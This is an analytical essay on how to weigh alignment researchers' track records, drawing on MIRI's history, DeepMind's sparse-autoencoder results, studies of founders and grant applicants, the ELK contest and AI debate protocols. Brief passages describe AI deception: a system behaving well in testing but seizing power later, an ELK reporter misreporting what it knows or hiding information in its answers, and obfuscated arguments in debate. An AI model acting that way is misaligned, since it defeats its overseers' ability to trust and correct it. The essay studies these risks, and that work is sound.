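Suppose a critic lists six confident claims that an author got wrong, and a reader wants to know whether the author is wrong about 10% of such claims or 40%. If the author has made 100 of them, the list barely helps, because a critic looking for six errors would probably find them at either rate. The chance of at least six is about 94% at the lower rate and nearly 100% at the higher one. If the author has made only ten, six or more errors are over 1,000 times as likely at the higher rate. The list could look the same in both cases, so the reader can't interpret it without knowing how many such claims the author made.

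Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's mistakes has this problem, and Garfinkel later explained why. A few years before writing the post, he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn the history of the AI risk community, and he came away thinking that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. When he wrote the post, he used the first examples that came to mind. He had planned to call these the main beliefs behind Yudkowsky's work, but realised that he couldn't defend the claim and that his sample could easily be biased. With more thought, he might have wanted to add favourable examples too. He didn't want to spend time on a full count, so he called the examples cherry-picked and added caveats.

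Garfinkel later considered it a significant oversight that he hadn't explained this process. The explanation helps his case in one way, since his impression came from much wider reading than the examples suggest. But a reader who hasn't done the same reading has to trust his impression.

One objection to the post was that someone could write a similar list about any public intellectual. A commenter compared Yudkowsky's early predictions about nanotechnology to a dumb high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people in their late teens and early twenties decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, start an organisation and spend years working on the problem. This is a reasonable answer, because if hardly any reliable thinker has made a mistake of that kind, even one is informative, and the number of attempts matters less.

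Garfinkel was less sure of some other entries. After comments from Shah and Habryka, he thought he might remove an example about Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments", which concern how any rational agent must behave, because it could be read more favourably. He also wanted to clarify his complaint about Yudkowsky's early belief that AI would improve very suddenly. He meant that the arguments available at the time had too many gaps to justify high confidence, not that researchers now agree the belief was false. So even a careful critic can be unsure, after publication, which of his examples are failures.

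### MIRI's change of proposal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, has changed its plans several times, as it described in a January 2024 strategy update. It began by trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how systems reason and pursue goals, which someone might eventually use to build a safe AI. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to research that involved more engineering. Since 2023 it has mostly campaigned for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

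In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the research it began in 2017 had "largely failed". That research sought new foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all modern AI systems. Soares meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. They thought it was going too slowly for the time that remained before very capable AI. Several staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. People sometimes say that MIRI admitted in 2020 that agent foundations had failed, but the admission covered only the 2017 project, and work on agent foundations continued.

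MIRI therefore abandoned the project without anyone having refuted it. Outsiders could hardly have done so, because MIRI kept most of its research private. The same update described some public work, such as Cartesian frames, a new framework for thinking about agents and their surroundings. But MIRI warned that its public work didn't represent its research overall. A reader trying to estimate MIRI's success rate lacks both the number of attempts and a representative sample of them.

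It is also unclear whether to classify agent foundations as a failure. An early contributor has called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems companies are building now. Ngo thinks it is one of the few kinds of alignment research that could lead to real scientific understanding. If the aim was to produce interesting theory, it has had some success, but nobody has used it to build a safe AI.

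### Two explanations for one failure

Soares wrote that he didn't know why the 2017 project had failed. The cause might have been MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the theory. The cause matters for judging MIRI's next proposal, to halt AI progress. If a capable team failed because alignment is extremely hard, other teams will probably fail too, and the case for a halt is stronger. If MIRI failed because its researchers weren't good enough, their failure is weak evidence of how hard alignment is, and readers also have more reason to doubt their judgement that the world needs a halt.

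In a hypothetical example, a reader thinks alignment is equally likely to be solvable in time or out of reach, and MIRI's team equally likely to be strong or weak. She assumes that a strong team would solve a solvable problem half the time and that a weak team would never solve it. When the team fails, her probability that alignment is out of reach should rise from 50% to 57%, and so should her probability that the team is weak. If she then learns which kind of team it was, her probability that alignment is out of reach should rise to 67% for a strong team or return to 50% for a weak one.

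People who admire MIRI have more reason than its critics to treat its failure as evidence for a halt. A critic who thinks the team was hopeless shouldn't take its failure as evidence that alignment is unsolvable or that it is easy, and 50% would still be an alarming figure.

Comparing MIRI with similar teams would help to separate the explanations, but hardly any other teams have tried the same thing. The 2017 project was unusual in trying to build AI without gradient descent. Its failure may mainly show that AI is hard to build any other way, which would make it weak evidence about whether other people can align ordinary language models. MIRI also has an obvious motive to blame the problem rather than itself. In 2020 it was already pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, and it said that losing hope in its own research hadn't made it less pessimistic about them.

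Readers can assess much of the case for a halt without deciding how good MIRI's researchers were. Soares gave his reasons in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He argued that the understanding needed to steer an AI system also helps people make it more capable, and probably does so sooner. He also thought that regulators couldn't tell real solutions from fake ones while the field had no mature theory of how AI minds work. Finally, he argued that a theory would have to work the first time an AI had a real opportunity to seize power, because a system that behaves well in the laboratory might behave differently once it could get away with more. He compared laboratory testing to making someone mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country.

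None of these arguments depends on MIRI having done good research. But the first depends partly on Soares's guess about whether capability gains would arrive before alignment gains, and his record is relevant to how much to trust that guess.

His record as a researcher matters less to whether a halt would work if governments agreed to one, since governments would have to enforce it. It may matter more to whether MIRI can persuade them to agree. Readers of the 2024 update asked how an institute that had hired people for technical research would manage in politics. One MIRI staff member dissented from the change, arguing that research was still the institute's greater strength in the longer term. But MIRI said its decision reflected unexpected success with the public as well as declining hope in technical solutions. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a moratorium was the most visited page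 on *TIME*'s website for a week.

If the campaign fails, some critics will presumably count it among MIRI's failures. That would be a little unfair, because MIRI wrote that policy efforts like this were very unlikely to save humanity and that it knew of no plan with better odds. A proposal that fails after its authors said it probably would is not evidence of overconfidence. The 2001 expectation of a superhuman AI by about 2010 is quite different, because it was held with confidence.

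### Wei Dai and Ngo on MIRI's strategy

In August 2026, MIRI's record came up in the comments on Ngo's history of the field, in which he accused other alignment researchers of having mostly sped up AI. Wei Dai, who had long been sceptical of MIRI's plans, thought Ngo gave too little weight to how bad people are at strategy and philosophy, MIRI included. Ngo had described how the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky was misled for eight years about AI with human-like general abilities. Dai pointed out that MIRI had spent about as long planning to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team that might include only one philosopher. If Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given MIRI more money in 2016, he said, it would have funded an attempt at this.

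Ngo replied that he mostly blamed Karnofsky for making a very similar mistake straight afterwards, not for the eight years themselves. He also asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited the plan MIRI had stated around 2013 and what a former employee had told him about its recruiting. He said that, as far as he could remember or find, MIRI hadn't clearly retracted the plan until much later. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving toward a more limited AI that would carry out a particular task. He didn't think this affected his argument much, but the exchange shows that even people who followed MIRI closely can disagree about what it was proposing and when.

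Ngo's main defence was that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". The plan's first step was to solve agent foundations, and MIRI didn't put large amounts of money and computing power into systems it didn't understand. He thought that if MIRI had succeeded at that step, it would also have understood agents well enough to be much less confused about strategy.

The strength of that defence depends on what the reader wants to know. MIRI's failure was cheap by the industry's standards. The institute spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, while the launch of ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into AI. That is a good reason to worry less about MIRI's failure than about one that released dangerous systems. But it is weak evidence that MIRI can judge whether a plan will work, because a hopeless plan can also fail cheaply. And since MIRI never got past the first step, nobody found out whether the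 later, more dangerous steps would also have failed without serious harm.

Ngo also complained that Dai's comment, the most upvoted one, hardly engaged with his post. He suspected Dai of overstating how far MIRI had meant to build the AI itself, and didn't see which of his specific points should change even if Dai was right. Dai answered that he had used general scepticism only to decide where to look, and had then named particular errors. He said these bore on Ngo's description of the early rationalist community, from which MIRI drew much of its support, as "a beacon of intellectual clarity". Dai thought the plan for a small team to build a Friendly AI was part of that supposed clarity.

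Dai is right about that sentence, since a bad plan is direct evidence against a claim that the planners saw clearly, but most of the rest of Ngo's post is correct. MIRI's mistakes don't show whether the researchers who developed RLHF behaved as Ngo describes, though those mistakes may weaken his explanation. If nearly everyone is bad at strategy, the RLHF researchers may have gone wrong for the same ordinary reason as MIRI.

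Dai also said that his scepticism had served him well, leading him to criticise MIRI's plans when most people on the forum supported them, and to decline to invest in Anthropic when few others declined. These are two successes from an unknown number of sceptical judgements. Like Garfinkel's list of failures, they have to be compared with the total number of judgements to show how reliable someone is.

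### Google DeepMind's negative result

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, also gave up much of its earlier plan, but published far more about why. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a tool that they and many other researchers had put a lot of effort into. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild those activations from a small number of active features. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept a person could recognise, so that they could see which concepts the model was using.

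Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the features, so the team tested whether the tool helped with a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful. The training data had 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The team tested its detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also added harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capitals.

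The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations directly. The team expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts but thought that detectors using a few autoencoder features might do better on unfamiliar ones, because they would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

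Detectors using one feature from the original autoencoders couldn't fit the training data. Combining several features closed most of the gap, but those detectors still did worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than ordinary probes, or 0.039 lower with the improved autoencoders, so the autoencoders were losing relevant information.

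Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the test was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The team had looked at individual autoencoder features and noticed that its harmless training prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team then removed this and other accidental differences, which probably helped the linear probe too. It thought it might have found these differences by other means, given more time.

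Even with this detail, it is hard to say exactly what failed. "Harmful intent" may not reduce to a few simple concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly. The team had also come to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder would do best in this comparison. One critic thought the experiment tested a general idea about interpretable classifiers and had been wrongly treated as evidence against autoencoders. But outsiders can use the published results to argue about the cause, which they can't do with MIRI's private research.

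The team said it wouldn't have changed direction because of this experiment alone. It also considered negative results from other projects. One of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple methods could match autoencoders at several jobs for which they had looked promising, though it didn't rule out that autoencoders might be useful elsewhere. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so anyone counting failures would have to decide whether this result is a second failure for them or more evidence of the first. In a later test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in artificial data where the researchers knew the right answer.

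Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders probably wouldn't transform interpretability soon, and that the field had perhaps invested too much in them, though they still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. By December, the team had a new proposal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives up on fully reverse-engineering models in favour of work on specific safety problems, with measurable tasks to show whether that work is succeeding. The team also advised researchers to try simple methods first and design new ones only when those fail. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited a case at Anthropic in which a simple way of adjusting a model's activations had worked better than more complicated techniques.

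That rule addresses the weakness that the March experiment exposed. A reader who knows only that the team's previous approach disappointed would think less of the new one. If she also knew why it disappointed, she could see that the new approach is less likely to go wrong in the same way.

### What happens to candour

Critics soon used the March results. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that the returns from reverse-engineering AI models had been "roughly nonexistent". They listed five lines of work that had disappointed, including sparse autoencoders, and said the field's track record should determine how much attention it gets. They recommended a rival approach that Hendrycks had helped develop, and listed several of its successes but no failures.

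The newsletter version of their article says that Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, the whole project of reverse-engineering models. The version published on AI Frontiers says only that DeepMind's researchers were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, one tool in that field. The AI Frontiers version matches the team's own frank announcement, which the newsletter version extends to the whole field.

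Hendrycks and Hiscott were entitled to cite the result, which does count against sparse autoencoders. It is less clear that it counts against the people who published it, because less careful researchers might have reported a success instead. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers behind the parallel study say that promising results repeatedly fooled them, and that the improvements vanished once they found a strong simple method to compare with. They had hoped the autoencoders would do better. If they had stopped at the weak comparisons, their record would have looked better, but everyone else would have known less. They had also noted in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that surprisingly few negative results on the subject had been published.

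Imagine two teams that each test ten methods, of which four fail. One publishes all ten results and the other publishes only its six successes. Their published success rates will be 60% and 100%, although the teams are equally good at inventing methods. If funders rely on those figures, the first team will learn to stop publishing its failures. Eventually all published records will look excellent, and nobody will be able to tell from them which teams are reliable.

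Readers should trust the first team's word more. In the earlier formula for source reliability, an author's endorsement is much weaker evidence if she endorses everything whenever she isn't tracking the truth. Publishing a negative result about a favourite method is evidence that she doesn't endorse everything. So DeepMind's results were a reason to think less of sparse autoencoders, and perhaps of the team's earlier decision to invest so heavily in them, but also a reason to give more weight to its next recommendation.

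Credit for disclosing a failure should have limits. Other negative results about autoencoders were already appearing, so the team might not have been able to hide its own for long. And if readers rewarded every disclosure, authors could admit minor failures and hide serious ones. MIRI's candor in 2020 also gave readers a reason to trust its honesty, but they had little help in judging its competence because it published its conclusion without the research behind it.

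A funder can reduce the problem by asking every applicant to list all the methods they have tried, including unpublished ones, and how each turned out. If an experienced applicant reports no failures, the funder should ask whether the list is complete, since the applicant is either remarkably good or leaving something out.

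## Whether earlier failures predict the next one

Suppose the applicant's list is honest and complete, and shows that all five of her methods failed. How much the funder should mark down the sixth depends on how often anyone's methods work and how much researchers differ in their success rates. A small model shows why, though it covers only how often an author's ideas work. It leaves out how far to trust her word and anything the funder could learn by checking the proposal itself.

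### A hard field and an easier one

Imagine that there are only two kinds of author. Good authors' ideas work 20% of the time, weak authors' ideas work 5% of the time, and an unknown author is equally likely to be either. Before the funder has seen any record, she should give a new idea this chance of working:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

Good authors fail 80% of the time and weak ones 95%, so each failure multiplies the odds that the author is good by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The odds start at 1 to 1, and after five failures they are:

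(0.80/0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.42 to 1

That gives the author about a 30% chance of being good. The sixth idea's chance of success is then 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 5%, or about 9.5%. Five failures in a row have lowered it by three percentage points.

The funder would learn much more from a single success. Good authors are four times as likely to succeed as weak ones, so one success with no failures makes it 80% likely that the author is good and raises the next idea's chance of success to 17%. About eight failures cancel one success, so an author who succeeds only after five failures is still more likely to be good than weak.

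Now suppose that in an easier field, good authors' ideas work 80% of the time and weak authors' ideas work 50% of the time. Each failure multiplies the odds that an author is good by 0.20/0.50, or 0.4, so five failures leave about a 1% chance. In the harder field, the funder would need 27 failures to be that sure. Failure is therefore weak evidence about an author where nearly everyone fails, but strong evidence where most people succeed. Proposals for aligning AI systems far more capable than today's presumably belong to the harder field. Building a slightly better detector for harmful prompts may belong to the easier one, and someone who fails at that five times is probably not very good at it.

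Even in the easier field, past failures lower the next idea's chance of success only from 65% to about 50%, because weak authors there still succeed half the time. So a funder can be almost certain that an author is weak and still have good reason to back her next idea.

### When someone knows the cause

The model uses only the fact that each method failed, but often somebody knows why it failed. Suppose the sixth method can work only if human raters notice a certain kind of mistake. The funder at first saw a 50% chance that raters could do this, and a 25% chance that the method would work if they could, which gives the same 12.5% as before. The five earlier methods then failed because raters kept missing such mistakes, so she lowers the 50% to 10%. The sixth method's chance of working falls to 2.5%.

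That is a much larger drop than five unexplained failures produced. The earlier results are evidence about the new proposal's content, not its author, so any method that needs the same assumption is now less likely to work, including one from a newcomer with no record.

A critic can tell whether her objection is about the proposal or its author by asking whether it would still hold if a stranger had made the proposal. "It relies on raters to catch mistakes they can't catch" would still hold, but "Her last five methods failed" would not. In a hard field, those five failures lower the estimated chance that the new method works only from 12.5% to 9.5%. Some objections about the author can be checked against the proposal. If a researcher always tests her methods on models too small to show the problem, the critic can see whether she has done so again. But the critic can't see from the proposal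 whether a researcher who habitually leaves out bad runs has done so again, so that objection remains about the author.

Strangers share assumptions surprisingly often. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, a small alignment organisation, describes a contest for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI system to report what it knows. In the contest's main example, one AI predicts what a camera will show of a room with a diamond in it, and a second AI, the reporter, answers questions using the first one's internal state. If a thief takes the diamond and plays the camera a film of it, an honest reporter will say that the diamond is gone. A bad reporter will work out what a person watching the film would believe and say that the diamond is still there. Contestants had to find a training method that produces an honest reporter.

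The contest drew 197 proposals, and the organisers could sort about 90% of them into a few families by the counterexamples they faced, meaning imaginable situations in which the method would reward the wrong reporter. Sixteen people or teams won prizes for versions of one idea, rewarding the reporter when its answers help another AI with some task. All of these versions face the same difficulty, which is that a reporter could pass hidden information to the other AI through its answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Knowing the winners' careers would add nothing to that objection. Karnofsky, the grantmaker, won prizes in two families, and his two ideas ran into different counterexamples, so a proposal's family is a better guide here to how it might fail than its author is.

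These counterexamples are worst cases that the organisers thought up, not experimental results, so they don't show that the methods would fail in practice. The Alignment Research Center also warned that failing to win a prize wasn't "a consistent signal" of a proposal's value. But it admitted it had underestimated how much entrants would converge on the same ideas.

The overlap may extend to much of the field. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares how different alignment techniques could fail and concludes that all but one are prone to generalisation problems, in which a model behaves well in training but not in new situations. If an author's method failed for that reason, the result counts against most of her rivals' methods too, and a critic who mentions it only when discussing her is being unfair.

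If an author has instead dropped the assumption that made her earlier work fail, her five failures count for little more than one, lowering the next idea's chance of success in the hard field only from 12.5% to 11.9%. But an author may be more likely than a stranger to reuse her own assumptions, so a reader who can't tell what a proposal assumes might reasonably treat the author's name as a hint.

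### Founders who try again

An unexplained failure helps predict another only if authors differ in some lasting way. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) studied this question in 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had received venture capital. It counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to, by the end of 2007. After adjustment for factors such as industry, year and the investors' experience, founders whose previous company had succeeded had a 30.3% chance of succeeding with the next one, compared with 21.8% for founders whose previous company had failed and 20.9% for first-time founders.

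So founders who had succeeded before were more likely to succeed again, as the model would predict, but founders who had failed did no worse than first-time founders. Lerner (2010) summarizes the same research in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* and gives slightly different figures of 20% for founders who had failed and 18% for first-time founders.

That is better than failed founders should have done if a record only reveals what someone was like all along. In that case the chances after a success and after a failure must average out to the first-timer's chance:

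0.209 × 30.3% + 0.791 × *x* = 20.9%

Solving for *x* gives about 18.4%. The failed founders beat that figure by more than three points, though the comparison is rough because the published percentages are regression estimates. Perhaps they had learned something, or perhaps those who raised money for a second company were better than failed founders in general.

Successful founders may not owe their advantage entirely to skill either. Part of it was a knack for entering the right industry at the right time. Timing mattered a great deal, since 52% of the computer companies founded in 1983 went public, compared with only 18% of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues also think that one success helps a founder attract better staff, suppliers and customers, which makes a second more likely. A researcher with one famous alignment result may likewise find it easier to get collaborators and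 computing power, which would give her next idea a better chance than a stranger's even if the first result was partly luck.

### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

Failure might also change people. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, looked for this effect among junior scientists who had applied for the most common research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They compared 561 applicants who scored just above the funding line with 623 who scored just below it. Before the decision, the two groups were alike on everything the study measured, including earlier publications and citations. The winners then got an average of $1.3 million over five years.

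Over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by scientists who had narrowly missed were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. The two groups published about the same number of papers per person, though the winners had more money.

These figures cover only scientists who stayed in the NIH system, and a near miss added about 12.6 percentage points to the chance of leaving it permanently. If the weaker scientists were the ones who left, those who remained would look better without anyone having improved. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the narrow winners who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, until the same share of each group was left. The near-miss group was still ahead, so departures don't seem to explain the whole difference.

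The study is careful, but it answers a different question from the funder's. It estimates how a failure affects a scientist and wasn't meant to measure what the failure reveals about her. Only a few points on a reviewer's score separated the two groups, so failing revealed almost nothing about which scientists were better. Wang and colleagues also say that early failure should not be taken as a negative signal for people who persevere. That seems too strong for failed safety methods, because reviewers reject a grant application before anyone carries out the project, whereas a refuted method has been tested and failed. Wang and colleagues themselves say they can't be sure how far the result extends beyond near misses.

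### Failing better

The number of past failures predicts little, but something else in the record might predict more. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens between one failure and the next. The researchers used 776,721 applications for the same type of NIH grant, the histories of 58,111 start-up companies, and 170,350 terrorist attacks, counting an attack as a success if anyone died.

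Their explanation is a simple model in which every attempt has many parts, as a grant application has a budget, a data plan and preliminary results. For each part, a person either reuses the best version from her last *k* attempts or makes a new one, whose quality is random. She makes a new one with probability:

p = (1 − x*)^α

Here x* is the quality of the best recent version, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a larger α means she more readily keeps what is already good. Lasting improvement requires *k* to be greater than 1/α, so two people with nearly identical habits can get very different results. If α is 0.6, for example, the threshold is about 1.7, so someone who draws on only her last attempt keeps losing good parts and stagnates, while someone who draws on her last two keeps improving.

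The data fit this fairly well. People who eventually succeeded and people who gave up had failed about the same number of times, and their first attempts were about equally good. The groups began to differ at the second attempt. Those who would eventually succeed did better than they had the first time, though the evidence of improvement was weak for grant applications (p = 0.09). They also tried again sooner after each failure. Yin and colleagues used only the timing of a scientist's first three failures to predict whether the scientist would eventually get a grant, and their predictions scored about 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

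The timing result is weaker than it looks. The study counted people as unsuccessful if they failed and were then inactive for at least five years. People who are losing interest will probably leave longer gaps between attempts before they stop, so the gaps may partly predict quitting rather than ability. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that people who went to another funder or started a company without venture capital also drop out of the data. Because this study and Wang's both use NIH applications, they are not wholly independent evidence.

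The finding about quality is more useful to someone reading an author's sixth proposal after five failures. The reader can ask whether the fifth method did better than the fourth, and whether the sixth keeps the parts that worked. An author who starts from scratch each time may have learned very little from the earlier failures.

### Who gets a sixth attempt

People who get another chance after failing are a selected group. In the venture capital data, 36.7% of founders who later started another funded company had succeeded with their first, compared with a 25.3% success rate for all first companies. Success evidently helped founders get funded again, so those who were funded again after failing must have had something else to recommend them to investors.

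Some investors seem to have been good at spotting skilled founders. Founders who had failed before succeeded 25.9% of the time when backed by more experienced firms, compared with 17.7% when backed by less experienced ones. For founders with a past success, the investors' experience made almost no difference. Gompers and colleagues note that experienced firms may also give more help after investing, so good judgement may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that failed founders differ a lot in ways that a count of failures doesn't capture.

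This can matter as much as the failures do. After five failures, the author in the hard field has a 30% chance of being good. If well-informed funders give a sixth grant to 60% of good authors in that position and only 20% of weak ones, learning that she received one should raise her chance of being good to about 56%. The chance that her next idea works should rise to about 13.4%, slightly above an unknown author's starting chance. If instead anyone can publish a sixth proposal, and weak authors are twice as likely as good ones to keep going because they don't notice that their approach is hopeless, a sixth proposal from her lowers the chance that her next idea works to about 7.6%.

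Some alignment authors need a laboratory's support to run their next experiment, while others need only a blog to publish their next proposal. But a funder can't count her own decision as evidence, and before she relies on another funder's approval, she should check that the other funder didn't rely on hers.

### The missing figures for alignment

Nobody appears to have published a dataset that follows alignment researchers from one proposal to the next and records how each turned out. The older *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* describes the field's lack of common knowledge about "what is abandoned and why" as a problem. Its successor, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, organises about 800 links and records things that didn't work, but its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. To calculate researchers' success rates from such a list, someone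 would also have to decide which of the other ideas had worked and match all the ideas to their authors.

Grant outcomes are somewhat easier to track. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) rated 23 grants from a fund that supports AI safety among other causes. Eleven had gone at least as well as expected, six had gone worse, and six had left too little public information to judge. The evaluator called this a 30 to 40% success rate, but eleven out of 23 is 48%, and the rate would be 74% if all the unclear grants had gone well. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better.

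That is the closest thing to a finding about track records in this field, and the evidence for it is weak. It rests on one person's quick internet searches, and the grants paid for things as different as YouTube videos about alignment and a community centre in Moscow. It also concerns experience rather than past success. The evaluator kept most of the individual ratings private to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, so nobody else can check the ratings or compare them with what the grantees did next.

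Without better data, the two-type calculation relies on guesses about the overall success rate and the difference between good and weak authors, which matters even more. Suppose the average idea has a 12.5% chance, as before, but good authors succeed 14% of the time and weak ones 11%. Five failures then lower the next idea's chance only to 12.4%. If good authors succeed 25% of the time and weak ones never do, the same five failures lower it to 4.8%. Critics who think a bad record is damning and defenders who think it means almost nothing could both be reasoning correctly from different guesses about how much authors differ.

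An experiment could help answer this. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety, and gave each idea to an AI system to carry out faithfully and then improve. Comparing authors requires putting their ideas through a similar process, as this study did, but almost everyone contributed only one idea. If each person had contributed ten, the results would show whether people whose first five ideas did badly also did badly with the other five, at least on problems that can be tested with today's models.

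Funders could also track their applicants. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and has announced its first 60 grantees. If it recorded what the applicants had tried before and how their projects turned out, it could start to replace the guesses with data. It would also need to track the applicants it rejected, or its figures would have the same gap as those for company founders.

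## How much of a safety proposal can be checked without trusting its author

Until funders have such data, the best way to rely less on an author's record is to check more of the proposal. How much a reader can check depends on what supports it. Nobody can test promises about conduct in advance, but an author may also offer a proof, an experiment, or her own judgement about AI systems that don't exist yet. Many proposals mix these three. Debate, a scalable oversight proposal from around 2018, is a useful example because people have proved theorems about it, run experiments on it and disagreed about whether it would work on the questions that matter.

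### The theorem behind debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other while a human judge decides who wins. In their example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge can then decide by checking how long an expedited passport takes, without hearing every argument about every destination. The method depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

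They supported the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. It shows that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to calculations that finish in a reasonable time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

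One example is counting the prime numbers in a huge range. Alice states the total and how many fall in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which half. They keep halving until only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about 30 rounds.

Anyone who has studied complexity theory can check the theorem's proof, which takes a few lines and uses a standard textbook result. But the theorem assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only", and said that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a particular setting is an empirical question. In their one experiment, two agents revealed pixels from images of handwritten digits to a simple classifier acting as judge. With six pixels, debate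 raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but this result couldn't show how well people would judge arguments in ordinary language.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They found ways to stop debaters from dodging questions or changing the meaning of their words partway through, but found no way to counter a tactic they called the obfuscated argument.

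A dishonest debater can defend a false answer with a long argument that contains a few wrong steps, even if she doesn't know which steps are wrong. She can construct such an argument fairly easily by adding plausible subclaims that are probably true if her answer is right and have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough of these, she has almost certainly assumed something false that supports her answer.

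Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example using RSA-2048, an enormous number that is very hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but if she could reliably say which, she could factor the number.

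In a long argument, the honest debater may be able to do little better than check steps at random. If every claim rests on ten subclaims, and each of those on ten more, six levels produce a million steps, and perhaps only one is wrong. The judge can't reject all long and fragile arguments, because an honest one may look the same.

The 2018 theorem is still true, but it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. The problem doesn't arise under that assumption, because a debater could factor the number. Christiano, who had co-written the original proposal, and Barnes now called their earlier hope "overly optimistic". Anyone could have found the assumption by reading the 2018 paper, but it took experience with real debates to show how much damage a dishonest debater could do when computing power was limited.

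Readers also had to take their negative findings partly on trust. Anyone can inspect the examples of obfuscated arguments they published. But they said they could see no way to tell such arguments from honest ones, and this is evidence only to the extent that they would probably have found a way if one existed. Barnes has since said that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

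### Two attempts at a repair

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially more. To avoid obfuscation, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, instead of breaking it into parts. For a complicated software change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own calculation is short. Breaking the argument into parts would save that work but bring back the obfuscation.

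Two years later, the same three researchers returned to the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), which lets the debaters break up the argument but changes the second debater's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If she is right about the direction of his error, she gains points, with more for a bigger error, and Bob loses the same number. In the last round, a human judges a claim directly.

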